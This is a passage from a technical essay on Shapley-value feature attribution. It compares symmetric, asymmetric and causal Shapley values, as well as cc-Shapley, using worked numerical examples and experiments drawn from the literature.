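Symmetry also limits how an analyst can influence the result. In Sundararajan and Najmi's product example, the order decides which feature gets nearly all the credit. A company could choose an order that plays down a sensitive feature, and symmetry would rule this out. The analyst would still choose the value function, which can also change the result a great deal. Publishing the order before training any model would prevent much of the abuse without requiring symmetry.

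More seriously, equal treatment of features depends on how the data are divided into features. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it is given both a person's location and income, and 0 otherwise. If location is a single feature, the Shapley value gives location and income 1/2 each. If location is stored as latitude and longitude, and the model needs both, each of the three features gets 1/3, so location gets 2/3 in total even though the information is the same. The Owen value restores the equal split if the analyst groups latitude with longitude, but the analyst has to choose the groups. One defence of ordinary symmetry is that the list of features is a fact about the model, whereas the groups are someone's opinion. This makes the Shapley value easier to reproduce, but it does not make the list of features a fair way to divide credit.

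### Measurement order and cost

Fisher objects to symmetry mainly because people usually measure features in a particular order, so equal weights can understate what an early check such as a physical exam contributes in practice.

One can reply that the model receives all its inputs at once, so the order in which a clinic measures them affects how much the exam helps doctors, not how the model uses it. But SHAP already imagines the features arriving one at a time. Fisher contrasts it with methods such as permutation importance, which alter one variable and leave the others alone, and attributes SHAP's local accuracy to its sequential approach. If an explanation needs an order, the usual one seems a better choice than an equal mixture that includes orders nobody follows. This argument is convincing when the explanation is meant to describe a diagnosis as it unfolds, but less so for an audit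 of the model, because the usual order in one clinic may not apply in the next.

Fisher's other objection concerns cost. In a game about a team's earnings, we can subtract the cost of recruiting each member. Suppose two people earn 1 each alone and 3 together, and recruiting the second costs 0.5. The net values are v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0.5 and v(12) = 2.5, and the Shapley value pays the first person 1.5 and the second 1. Without the recruiting cost, each would get 1.5, so the second person's pay falls by exactly that cost. Once the game includes such costs, the order of recruitment is arbitrary, and it is reasonable to treat people with equal net contributions equally.

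The same method does not work for predictions because a swab's cost is in money and its contribution to the prediction is a change in probability. Fisher argues that symmetry therefore has a clearer justification for teams than for models, where the order of measurement often reflects costs that the value function leaves out.

An analyst could put everything in the same units by replacing the prediction with the money saved through better treatment, minus the cost of the tests. The attributions would then add up to the clinic's net gain, so they would no longer explain the prediction.

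Unequal order weights are also a poor substitute for subtracting a feature's cost from its credit. A recruiting cost always lowers a person's pay, but putting an expensive feature last raises its credit if its interaction terms are all positive. In the screening example, the swab loses credit by coming last only because its interaction with the fever is negative. Unequal order weights make sense if the reason cost matters is that it determines which test comes first.

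For researchers who have such information, Fisher suggests that choosing the value function and the order weights directly may be easier than finding a variation of symmetry that implies the right weights. The attributions are then unique because the researcher has specified both, and the weights need their own justification. This might come from the order of measurement, from costs or, as Fisher also mentions, from known causal relationships among the features.

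## Asymmetric Shapley values and causal order

Anyone who gives up symmetry needs another basis for weighting the orders. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019; published at NeurIPS 2020) proposed using causal knowledge, for example that age affects education but not the reverse. Their asymmetric Shapley values are random-order values used to explain a model, usually with weight only on orders that place known causes before their effects.

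### The objection to an even split

Frye and colleagues object to how symmetry treats redundant features, which carry the same information about the model's output. Because they use conditional expectations, two features contribute equally when learning either one gives the same average model output, whatever else we know. They think this happens most often when each feature determines the other. Symmetry then gives both features equal credit, even if we know that one causes the other.

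Take a feature X₂ that is an exact copy of its cause X₁, such as a computer's record of a thermometer reading. The model reads only X₂, and its prediction is 1 above its average output. Either feature reveals the other, so

v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = 1

The interaction term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the second feature we learn adds nothing. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit:

| Orders | X₁ (cause) | X₂ (copy) |
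|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ |
| Cause first | 1 | 0 |
| Cause last | 0 | 1 |

Putting the cause first gives credit to the thermometer reading, even though the model never uses it. The rationale is that everything in the record came from the thermometer. Someone debugging the model may prefer to put the cause last, which gives credit to the record, the feature the model uses.

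The result in this example depends on the value function. If we fill in missing features independently of the known ones, learning X₁ does not change the average output, so v(1) = 0 and v(2) = v(12) = 1. There is then no interaction to divide, and every order gives (0, 1). Frye and colleagues therefore insist on conditional expectations, arguing that a method has to model the correlations correctly before it can use causal knowledge.

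Features can also contribute equally without being redundant. Suppose a model outputs x₁x₂, where the two features are independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and both equal 1 in the input. Learning either one raises the average output from 0.25 to 0.5, so they contribute equally. Because they are independent, the argument about copies is not a reason to reject an even split here.

### Causes first or causes last

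The formula is the one for random-order values, so the user only has to choose the weights. Frye and colleagues describe two main choices:

- The distal choice puts equal weight on every order in which each known cause comes before its known effects, and none on the others. It favours explanations in terms of root causes.
- The proximate choice puts equal weight on every order in which each known effect comes before its causes. It favours explanations in terms of immediate causes.

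If the user knows nothing about the causes, both choices give the Shapley value. A user who knows only one root cause can still use the method by putting that cause first and leaving the rest in any order. A complete causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, may leave only one possible order.

Most causes determine their effects only partly. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, worked out a linear case with a gene measurement G and a disease state D, both with mean 0 and variance 1. D equals γG plus independent noise, and the model outputs β₁G + β₂D. With the cause first, the attributions are

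φ_G = (β₁ + β₂γ)G

φ_D = β₂(D − γG)

With the cause first, the gene G gets credit for its direct effect and its effect through the disease state D. D gets credit only for the part of its effect that G does not predict. If the model uses only D (β₁ = 0, β₂ = 1), γ is 0.5 and both features equal 1, G and D get 0.5 each. The symmetric Shapley values are 0.25 for G and 0.75 for D, and with the cause last they are 0 and 1.

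A causal arrow also affects features it does not connect. If we add a third feature C with no known causal relation to G or D, the allowed orders are G, D, C; G, C, D; and C, G, D. G precedes C in two of these three orders, compared with half the time under equal weights on all six orders, so the arrow from G to D tends to move G ahead of C.

### What the remaining axioms determine

Frye and colleagues write that asymmetric Shapley values "uniquely satisfy" efficiency, linearity and the null-player property. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) repeat in their survey *Causal Machine Learning* that these values "uniquely satisfy the other axioms" once symmetry is dropped. A reader could take this to mean that the three axioms determine a single attribution, as Shapley's four do.

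A whole family of rules satisfies the three axioms. In the copied-cause example, rules in this family give (½, ½), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the user picks among them by choosing the weights. Frye and colleagues write that any distribution over orders satisfies the axioms, so their claim makes sense as a claim about the family. The survey's short version leaves this out.

Even as a claim about the family, it needs the monotonicity condition from Weber's theorem, because the three axioms alone also allow negative weights.

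A causal graph does not always determine the weights either. Any weights on the three orders of G, D and C that place G before D respect the arrow from G to D. Equal weights are a convention, which a user can defend as the natural default when nothing else distinguishes the orders. That is also the usual defence of the Shapley value, so choosing equal weights reintroduces a limited form of equal treatment.

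### The experiments

Frye and colleagues ran four experiments, summarising many explanations by averaging each feature's attribution for the correct class over a data set. These averages add up to the model's accuracy minus the accuracy it would have with no features. Accuracy here means how often an answer sampled from the model's predicted probabilities would be right, rather than how often its most likely answer is right.

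#### Census data

They trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy on the test set was 84.7%, and 76% of people belong to the larger class. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which include marital status, education and working class. This leaves 4! × 8! = 967,680 of the 12! possible feature orders, or one in 495.

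When Frye and colleagues filled in missing features independently, marital status got much more credit than relationship, a feature with values such as "husband". With conditional expectations and equal weights on all orders, the two got equal credit because they are closely correlated. Putting the four causes first had a bigger effect. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Frye and colleagues explain that sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours well enough to be a strong predictor of income on its own.

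This result describes what we can learn about the prediction from sex when we know none of the features that come after it in the causal order. It does not show that the network uses the sex column heavily.

#### Fair and unfair admissions

The next experiment used artificial data on college admissions, with gender, test score and department as the recorded features. In the fair version, gender affects admission only through the choice of department. Men get in more often, 62% against 38%, because more women apply to the more competitive department. In the unfair version, applicants also benefit from an unrecorded referral, which men receive with probability 2/3 and women with probability 1/3. The admission rates, 64% and 36%, are close to those in the fair version.

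Frye and colleagues treated department as a legitimate channel for gender's influence and used only orders in which department comes before gender. Gender's attribution then measures what gender adds once we know the department. It was close to 0 for the network trained on the fair data and clearly above 0 for the other network. Ordinary Shapley values were not 0 for any feature in either network, so they could not distinguish the two networks.

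The printed formula for the fair version has the departments reversed. It makes admission easier in the department most women choose, so it would admit about 62% of women and 38% of men. Swapping the department labels gives the reported rates.

The test works on these data because the experimenters knew the causal structure. With real admissions data, someone has to decide whether department choice is a legitimate channel, and the attribution depends on that decision.

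#### Brain signals

The third experiment used one-second recordings of electrical activity in the brain, each with 178 time steps. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, classified whether a seizure was under way. Only chronological order was allowed, so the asymmetric method is the fixed-order rule that is a counterexample to SHAP's uniqueness theorem. The asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, whereas the Shapley values varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole recording.

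Frye and colleagues conclude that the later steps add little once we know the early ones. That is a fair reading of the asymmetric values. But they computed the Shapley values by filling in missing steps independently and the asymmetric values with conditional expectations, so some of the contrast between the two could come from the value function instead of the order.

#### Accuracy with fewer features

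The last experiment tested a useful consequence of putting some features first. If a set U always precedes the other features, the average attributions of the features in U add up to the accuracy the model gains from U alone. The average attributions of the rest add up to the accuracy we would lose by dropping them. Frye and colleagues trained a separate network on each initial stretch of the brain recordings, and the networks' accuracies closely matched the running totals of the asymmetric values.

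For choosing features, this is an advantage over Shapley values, whose sums over a subset generally have no such meaning. In the copied-cause example, each feature has a Shapley value of ½, which suggests that dropping either would make the model worse. The asymmetric values (1, 0) correctly show that a model retrained on X₁ alone would do as well.

### Computing with allowed orders

Computing asymmetric Shapley values exactly means averaging over every feature order that respects the causal graph. We can approximate them by sampling orders, but the sampler has to draw each allowed order with equal probability, and a simple sampler may not. Suppose the features are G, D and C, with an arrow from G to D, and we choose the first feature by tossing a fair coin between G and C. The order C, G, D then has probability ½ instead of ⅓. Two of the three allowed orders start with G, so G should come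 first with probability ⅔.

In general, the right probability for each possible first feature is the share of allowed orders that begin with it, and the same applies at every later step. A sampler of this kind therefore has to count orders. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) note in *Beyond Shapley* that this is intractable for arbitrary graphs. They give an exact counting method for graphs in which at most one path connects any two features when arrow directions are ignored. For other graphs, they point to known random-walk methods that sample orders almost uniformly.

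They also avoid going through the orders one by one. As with the usual Shapley formula, only the set of features before i matters, so they group the orders by that set. In a tree-shaped graph, where every feature has at most one direct cause, a feature's causes always come before it and its effects always come after, so the set can vary only in the unrelated features. A standard test network called Child, which they simplified slightly, has 7.41 × 10¹¹ allowed orders but only about 2,003 different preceding sets per feature on average. Their program found all these sets and counted the orders that produce each one in less than a second.

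The authors expect few possible preceding sets when the tree is shallow, but the number of branches can matter more than the depth. If one cause has 20 direct effects, the tree is very shallow, yet each effect can follow any of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 subsets of the other effects. In a single chain of causes, however long, each feature has only one possible preceding set.

Respecting causal order can also make an otherwise hard computation easy. Suppose one feature causes all the others, and the others are independent once we know it, like a disease and its symptoms. For data of this kind, computing ordinary Shapley values is intractable even for models that depend on a single feature. Companeetz and colleagues prove that asymmetric values take only polynomial time for any family of models whose Shapley values are tractable with independent features, such as decision trees. The proof uses the fact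 that the disease always comes first:

- Its attribution is v(disease), which requires only two averages of the model's output.
- Once we know the disease, the symptoms are independent and can appear in any order. Their attributions are therefore ordinary Shapley values for independent features.

The theorem assumes that the probability network is also the causal graph. According to the paper, this is not always appropriate, because arrows in a probability network need not stand for causes.

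Sampling 1,000 orders gave an average relative error of about 8% on the Child network, and the largest relative errors were on values close to 0. Drawing 1,000 orders took 1.1 seconds, and drawing 30,000 took 10.8 seconds.

Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, does not carry over to asymmetric Shapley values. Van de Wiel and colleagues explain that it samples sets of features using the same weights for every feature, but without symmetry a set's weight depends on the feature. They derived their own set weights and sampling method. With one gene feature, one disease state that depends on it and 12 other features, there are 43.6 billion allowed orders but only 12,288 allowed sets.

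### Interactions that favour the later feature

Van de Wiel and colleagues also claim that order doesn't matter if we treat the features as independent, because symmetric and asymmetric values are then equal. This is true of their linear model, which has no interaction terms when missing features are filled in independently.

The claim is false for the product x₁x₂ with independent coin flips. At the input (1, 1), the prediction is 0.75 above the baseline of 0.25. Revealing x₁ first gives attributions of (0.25, 0.5), and revealing x₂ first gives (0.5, 0.25), because the interaction term of 0.25 goes to the feature revealed second. Order matters whenever interaction terms remain, whether they come from dependent features, as with the copied cause, or from how the model combines its inputs. The mistake does not affect their study, which uses conditional expectations.

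Coming first can also lower a feature's value. For the product, x₁ gets 0.25 when it comes first, against a Shapley value of 0.375. Frye and colleagues write that putting the four causes first in the census experiment makes their values at least as large as before, but this is not true in general. Coming first raises a cause's value when the cause overlaps with its effects, and lowers it when the features reinforce each other.

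This is a problem for root-cause analysis, which looks for the original source of a fault, such as the upstream setting in a phone network that slowed down a user's connection. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, tested the method for this use. They measured each feature's contribution by how much it reduces the variance of the quantity to be predicted, and constructed cases in which the cause gets too little credit.

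In one case, X₁ causes X₂ through X₂ = X₁ + 2Y, where X₁ and Y are independent standard normal variables, and the target is (X₁ + X₂)². The target then equals 4(X₁ + Y)², so X₁ and Y play identical roles, and its variance is 128. Multiplying out the square shows where the variance comes from:

- 4X₁² contributes 32.
- 4Y² contributes 32.
- 8X₁Y contributes 64.

With the cause first, X₁ gets only the 32 that it explains alone, and X₂ gets the other 96. The root cause therefore receives a quarter of the credit, although the scheme is meant to favour root causes.

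A defender can reply that the 64 must be allocated among the features for the contributions to add up, and that no fact about the target determines how. The asymmetric value also has a definite meaning here, since X₁ alone removes only a quarter of the variance. This answers the objection that the numbers are wrong, but an engineer who uses them to rank possible causes could still overlook the root cause.

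Kelen and colleagues propose using additive models, which are sums of functions of single features and so cannot represent a product such as 8X₁Y. They prove that in such models two independent features always contribute the same amounts in either order. Order can still matter when features share noise. Let A and B be independent with variance 1, X₁ = 0.1A + B, X₂ = 0.1A − B, and let the target be A. Then A = 5X₁ + 5X₂, which is additive, but each feature alone explains only about 1% of the variance, so whichever comes second gets the other 99%. Kelen and colleagues call this example unnatural and found no sign of such cases in their data.

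They did find strong interactions in real data. In a data set on violent crime in 2,215 US communities, the share of residents aged 12 to 29 reduced the variance by 7.58% on its own, and the share of men who had never married reduced it by 9.22%. The two features have a correlation of 0.79, so one would expect them to overlap, but together they reduced the variance by 22.70%, more than the sum of their separate reductions. If the age feature comes first, the marriage feature gets 15.12%, compared with 9.22% alone. With an additive model, the joint reduction fell to 10.83%, and the marriage feature gets 3.25% in the same order.

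The remedy explains a different model, which can fit the data less well. On air-quality data from five Chinese cities, an additive model left 83% of the variance unexplained, against 63% for an unrestricted one. The gap was much smaller on the crime data, 41% against 38%. Letting related features interact within groups reduced the gap further.

Their largest test used 19.3 million records from a mobile phone network, with 78 features in 10 groups and download speed as the target. Experts drew the causal graph, which allows 1,134 orders but only 62 starting sets, so 62 models were enough. The full model cut the variance from 93.35 to 41.28, and interactions between groups accounted for only 2.80 of that reduction. Most groups got similar credit under additive and unrestricted models. The exception was dimensioning, which contributed 0.84 under additive models and 1.59 under unrestricted ones.

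Kelen and colleagues take the modest differences as a sign that the causal order is correct. But the figure of 2.80 only compares two models that use all the features, so it would be the same if every causal arrow were reversed. Overall, they find that asymmetric values generally perform well and are highly effective when such interactions are absent.

### Genes, disease state and survival

Van de Wiel and colleagues used the method to study a common question in medicine, how much genetic data add to ordinary clinical information. They had data on 845 colorectal cancer patients, 253 of whom had a relapse or another event that ended relapse-free survival. They trained on 676 patients and tested on 169. The features were gene measurements, disease state (the tumour's stage), gender, age and tumour site. The best model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

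The C-index is roughly the probability that a model ranks two patients' risks in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing. The full model scored 0.754, and a model without the genes scored 0.731. This small loss of 0.023 understates how much the genes matter, because disease state carries some of the same information and partly makes up for their absence.

The authors assumed that genes affect disease state and allowed only orders that put genes first of the two. They then divided the 0.254 above guessing among the features:

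| Feature | Equal weights | Genes before disease state |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Disease state | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Genes gain 0.043, of which 0.029 comes from disease state and 0.014 from age, gender and tumour site. The assumed arrow does not involve the last three, but it also moves the genes earlier relative to them, as in the example with G, D and C.

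Both columns describe the same trained model and the same patients, so the higher figure for genes comes from the assumed order and is not new evidence about cancer. The paper also reports that the genes' attributions differ more strongly between tumour stages under the asymmetric version, and concludes that this version captures more of the effect that passes through disease state. The assumed order already makes that result likely. Biology supports the order, since changes in genes are often close to the root cause of a disease. The paper warns against reading the values causally without further assumptions.

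The method addresses a more sensible question than removing the genes does. The drop of 0.023 from removing them measures what genes add when everything else is known, which is much like putting them last in the order. A researcher who believes that genes drive the disease has good reason not to judge them only by what they add after everything else.

### When the outcome causes the features

In many prediction problems, the outcome causes the features. Diabetes, for instance, raises the blood sugar that a doctor uses to detect it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, examined what Shapley values do in such cases. In their running example, a patient has eaten breakfast before a test, and the glucose reading is

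G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

Here C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes, but its Shapley values tend to be negative when C is high, as if a large breakfast protected against the disease. If we know that glucose is high, a large breakfast is another possible explanation for it, which makes diabetes less likely. This is collider bias, in which knowing a shared effect links its causes.

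Asymmetric Shapley values avoid the problem in this example. Breakfast causes glucose, so it comes first, and it gets 0 because knowing breakfast alone doesn't help predict diabetes. Martin and Haufe tested a version that explains the outcome Y instead of a particular model's output. The two versions agree if the model predicts as well as possible. The version they tested was the only earlier causal method in their comparison that behaved well on this example.

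They found inconsistent behaviour when a third variable lies between a feature and the outcome. Compare two chains:

- X → M → Y, where the outcome is the last effect
- Y → M → X, where the outcome is the root cause

In the chain X → M → Y, X comes first and gets credit for all the information it provides about Y. In the chain Y → M → X, M comes first, and X gets 0 however strongly it predicts Y on its own, because it adds nothing once we know M. Putting causes first therefore favours the feature farthest from the outcome when the outcome is an effect, and the nearest feature when the outcome is a cause.

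Their alternative, cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley), keeps the Shapley weights. It uses the observed value of the feature under study but sets the known features by intervention, which cuts them off from their own causes. This removes collider bias, and breakfast gets a value of 0.

Suppose every variable in a chain is an exact copy of the one before it, Y is a fair coin flip and all three equal 1. The amount to divide is 1 − ½ = ½. Working through the definitions gives

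| Chain | Method | X | M | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | Asymmetric, cause first | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| X → M → Y | cc-Shapley | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Y → M → X | Asymmetric, cause first | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Y → M → X | cc-Shapley | ¼ | ½ | ¾ |

With cc-Shapley, X gets ¼ in both chains, but in the chain that starts with Y the attributions add up to more than the amount to divide. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their values generally lack local accuracy, the property that attributions sum to this amount. They argue that treating features unequally removes the false associations. For a user who needs the attributions to account for the whole prediction, losing local accuracy may be worse than the inconsistency.

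Defenders of asymmetric values can also reply that Frye and colleagues set out to explain a model's output, which comes after all the features even when the real outcome comes before them. In both chains the best model can use M alone, and the attributions differ only because the user has specified that M is an effect of X in one case and its cause in the other. The method is designed to use that information. The criticism is stronger when people use the values to learn about diabetes itself rather than about a model that predicts it.

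Martin and Haufe also compared ordinary Shapley values with cc-Shapley on other data. In an artificial diabetes example with body mass index, average blood sugar and glucose, the Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and cc-Shapley reversed this. On real measurements of eight proteins, where the task was to predict one called PKA, two others had mixed or partly negative Shapley values, and cc-Shapley brought their attributions closer to their individual association with PKA. The method needs a known causal graph and several fitted models for each feature, and Martin and Haufe did not try to make it scale.

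Asymmetric values also need causal knowledge, although less of it, and a mistake can reverse the explanation. In the copied-cause example, treating the record as the cause and the thermometer as the copy changes the values from (1, 0) to (0, 1). No amount of data on the two features could reveal the error, because they always have the same value. Frye and colleagues accept this in exchange for flexibility and advise users to have an expert verify any causal relation before using it.

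Even knowing the correct causal order may not be enough. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are both copies of an unrecorded third variable, and the model again reads only X₂. Neither feature causes the other, so the distal choice allows both orders and gives (½, ½), although changing X₁ would not change the prediction. The order cannot fix this, because the credit for X₁ comes from the conditional expectations. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead changes the value function, setting the known features by intervention, and presents this as a "more direct and robust way" to use causal knowledge.

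## Causal Shapley values, which keep symmetry

Tom Heskes, Evi Sijben, Ioan Gabriel Bucur and Tom Claassen presented *Causal Shapley Values* at the same 2020 conference as the asymmetric method. They use causal knowledge to compute the value function and then average over all orders with equal weight, as SHAP does.

### Observing a feature and setting it

The method's value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] − E[f(X)]

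where X_S are the features in S and x_S are their values in the input we want to explain. The do-operator comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality and denotes an intervention. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, define do(X = x) as replacing the process that normally produces X with the assignment X = x. The causes of X then no longer affect it, but its own effects still respond to the new value.

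For instance, if we see 30 degrees in a computer's record, we can infer that the thermometer read 30 degrees. If we type 30 into the record ourselves, we learn nothing about the thermometer. But holding the thermometer at 30 degrees also changes the record.

Parafita and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an employee's salary from age, education and seniority. Age affects education, and education affects seniority. Suppose that only education is known. There are three ways to fill in the other two features:

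- The marginal value function draws age and seniority from the whole data set, whatever the person's education.
- The conditional value function draws both from people with the same education. The typical age then changes with education, although getting a degree doesn't change anyone's age.
- The interventional value function draws age from the whole data set and lets seniority respond to education.

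SHAP users may know the word "interventional" from an earlier proposal by Janzing and colleagues, who applied the do-operator to the model's inputs instead of the features in the world. Changing one input doesn't change the others, so their version reduces to the marginal value function. Heskes and colleagues called their own version "causal" to distinguish it from this one. The marginal version suits someone who only wants to know how a model responds to its inputs, while the causal version also counts a feature's effects on the other features.

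### The weights on the orders

Heskes and colleagues begin with a random-order value, which allows any probabilities on the orders. They call equal probabilities, which give the usual Shapley formula, an obvious choice.

The paper then lists symmetry among the properties of the resulting values and states that it "holds for marginal, conditional, and causal Shapley values alike". Unequal weights on the feature orders are a separate option. The paper describes the choice between equal and unequal weights as "orthogonal" to the choice between observing and intervening. It uses the name asymmetric causal Shapley values for the combination of intervention with orders that place causes before their effects.

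Causal Shapley values keep symmetry, unlike asymmetric Shapley values. The two are easy to confuse on this point because both start from a causal graph and papers often discuss them together. In the slides *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur (2025) presents restricting the orders and intervening on the features as two different ideas, and notes the loss of symmetry only for the first.

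Gevaert and Saeys (2024) make the same distinction in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. They describe an attribution method by the behaviour it explains, the way it removes features and the weights it uses to combine the results. They list causal Shapley values among the methods with Shapley's weights, and asymmetric Shapley values among those with other weights.

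Young's theorem applies to any value function, including one based on interventions. Once a user has chosen the interventional value function, local accuracy, consistency and symmetry therefore leave only the causal Shapley values. With equal weights, the user does not have to justify the order weights separately, as a user of asymmetric values must.

### Direct and indirect effects

When we set a feature i, the average output can change for two reasons. The model receives a new value for i, and other features may shift because i causes them. Heskes and colleagues separate the two by computing an intermediate average. Let S be the features already set and U the features still unknown after i joins. Then

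direct effect = E[f(U, xᵢ, x_S) | do(x_S)] − E[f(U, Xᵢ, x_S) | do(x_S)]

indirect effect = E[f(U, xᵢ, x_S) | do(x_S, xᵢ)] − E[f(U, xᵢ, x_S) | do(x_S)]

In the direct effect, the model's input for i changes from its usual spread of values to xᵢ, while the unknown features keep their distribution. In the indirect effect, the input for i stays at xᵢ, while the distribution of the unknown features changes because of the intervention. The average output after the first change cancels when we add the two effects, which leaves the marginal contribution of i.

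In a linear example, a disease state D equals 0.5G plus independent noise, where G is a gene measurement and both G and D average 0. The model outputs G + D, and both features equal 1, so the prediction is 2 and the baseline is 0.

| Order | G, direct | G, indirect | D, direct | D, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D, G | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

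If we set G first, the model's G input rises from an average of 0 to 1, and the average of D rises to 0.5. Setting D then adds the remaining 0.5. If we set D first, G stays at its average because D does not cause it, and D is already fixed when we later set G. Averaging the two orders gives causal Shapley values of 1.25 for G and 0.75 for D.

The marginal value function can only produce direct effects and gives each feature 1. The conditional value function also gives each feature 1 but splits it into a direct part of 0.75 and an "indirect" part of 0.25. For D, the indirect part is credit for what the disease state reveals about the gene, although the disease does not change the gene.

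### What symmetry compares

The model G + D treats its two inputs identically, and both equal 1, yet their causal Shapley values differ. This does not violate symmetry, because symmetry compares the features' contributions to the value function. Setting G alone raises the average output by 1.5 and setting D alone raises it by 1, so the two do not contribute equally. Heskes and colleagues likewise write that symmetry concerns the contributions, not the function values.

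Each feature alone is worth 1 under the marginal value function and 1.5 under the conditional one, so symmetry requires equal credit in both cases. But causal knowledge can lead to unequal credit under a symmetric rule by changing which features count as equal.

### Two places where causal knowledge can enter

The copied pair shows how the value function and the order weights together determine the attributions. X₂ is an exact copy of its cause X₁, and the prediction is 1 above the average. The table compares a model that uses only X₂ with one that uses only X₁. Each pair of numbers gives the attributions of X₁ and X₂, in that order.

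| Value function | Order weights | Model reads only X₂ | Model reads only X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | equal | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Marginal | cause first | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Conditional | equal | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Conditional | cause first | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Interventional | equal | (½, ½) | (1, 0) |
| Interventional | cause first | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

For the model that reads X₂, setting X₁ also changes its copy, so v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = 1, as under conditional expectations. Equal weights on the two orderings then give each feature half the credit. For the model that reads X₁, setting X₂ does not change X₁, so v(2) = 0 and v(1) = v(12) = 1. There is no interaction to divide, and X₁ gets all the credit in either order.

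The conditional value function gives the two models the same attributions, because they always give the same output on real data. The interventional value function gives them different attributions when all feature orderings have equal weight, but the same attributions when the cause always comes first.

This last result holds more generally. Heskes and colleagues prove that intervening and observing give the same attributions if we use only cause-first orders and there are no hidden common causes. In these orders, we already know a feature's causes when we learn its value, so observing it adds no information about the features that came before it. The asymmetric method avoids the misleading averages because it never uses an effect to infer its cause.

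The two value functions also differ when the features have a hidden common cause. If both features copy an unrecorded variable and the model uses X₂, the interventional value function gives (0, 1) in every order.

The choice of order still affects which feature gets credit for an indirect effect. Frye and colleagues objected to splitting credit evenly between a cause and its copy, but causal Shapley values also do this for the model that uses X₂. Giving all the credit to the root cause still requires giving up symmetry.

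### Four explanations of the same correlation

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on four causal structures that produce the same data. The average of X₂ given X₁ is αX₁, and the model outputs βX₂. In the chain, X₁ causes X₂, as season affects temperature. In the fork, X₂ causes X₁. In the third structure, a hidden factor affects both, as a genetic predisposition might affect both obesity and sleep apnoea. In the cycle, the two features affect each other. With α = 0.5, β = 1 and both features equal to 1, their formulas give these attributions for X₁ and X₂:

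| Method | Chain | Fork | Hidden common cause | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional, equal weights | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Conditional, causes first | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Causal, equal weights | (0.25, 0.75) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Causal, causes first | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.75) |

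Neither the marginal nor the equal-weight conditional values change across the four structures, so they cannot reflect causal knowledge. The asymmetric method of Frye and colleagues, in the third row, gives X₁ credit even when only a hidden factor links it to X₂.

The two causal rows differ only for the chain. Heskes and colleagues say the choice between them depends on the context. Some theories of causal judgement hold that people consider several possible scenarios, which fits averaging over both orders. Others hold that people mostly credit the first event in a sequence, which fits putting the cause first.

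### A causal link of zero strength

Heskes and colleagues use the XOR function, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1 and 0 otherwise, to show a problem with unequal weights. If the features are independent and each is 1 half the time, the baseline is ½, and when the output is 1 each feature has a Shapley value of ¼. If a user then adds a causal arrow of zero strength from X₁ to X₂, the data and the model stay the same, but the asymmetric values change to 0 for X₁ and ½ for X₂, because X₁ alone does not change the average output.

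The supplement extends the test to links of any strength. When X₁ influences X₂ so that the two features agree 60% of the time, the baseline is 0.4, and the output at the input (0, 0) is 0. For that input, the causal Shapley values with equal weights are −0.25 and −0.15 for X₁ and X₂, and the asymmetric values are 0 and −0.4. As the link weakens to nothing, the causal values move smoothly to −0.25 each. The asymmetric values move to 0 and −0.5, and jump to −0.25 each only when the user deletes the arrow from X₁ to X₂. Simulations, repeated 100 times with small neural networks trained on 100 data points each, showed the same jump.

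A user of asymmetric values can avoid this by listing only causes that clearly matter. The user then has to decide how strong a link must be to count, and a small disagreement about a weak link can produce a large difference in the attributions.

### What the user has to supply

We can compute the interventional averages without an experiment if we know the causal order and there are no hidden common causes. We draw the unknown features in causal order, each from its usual distribution given its causes, using a cause's known value if it has one and its drawn value otherwise. When drawing a feature, we ignore the known values of its effects.

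Users rarely know the complete causal order, so Heskes and colleagues let them sort the features into groups and order only the groups. For each group, the user also has to say whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other. Fixing one member's value affects how we draw the others only if they influence each other. If all features are in one group, assuming a common cause gives the marginal Shapley values and assuming mutual influence gives the conditional ones, so both older methods are special cases.

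The asymmetric method needs the same partial order but not the second piece of information. Getting that second piece wrong can matter as much as reversing an arrow, since it moves the attribution of X₁ between 0 and 0.25 in the table above. Users who are unsure can compute the attributions under several assumptions. Bucur mentions a study of socioeconomic factors and the spread of COVID-19 that used three plausible partial graphs.

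### Bike rentals and dementia

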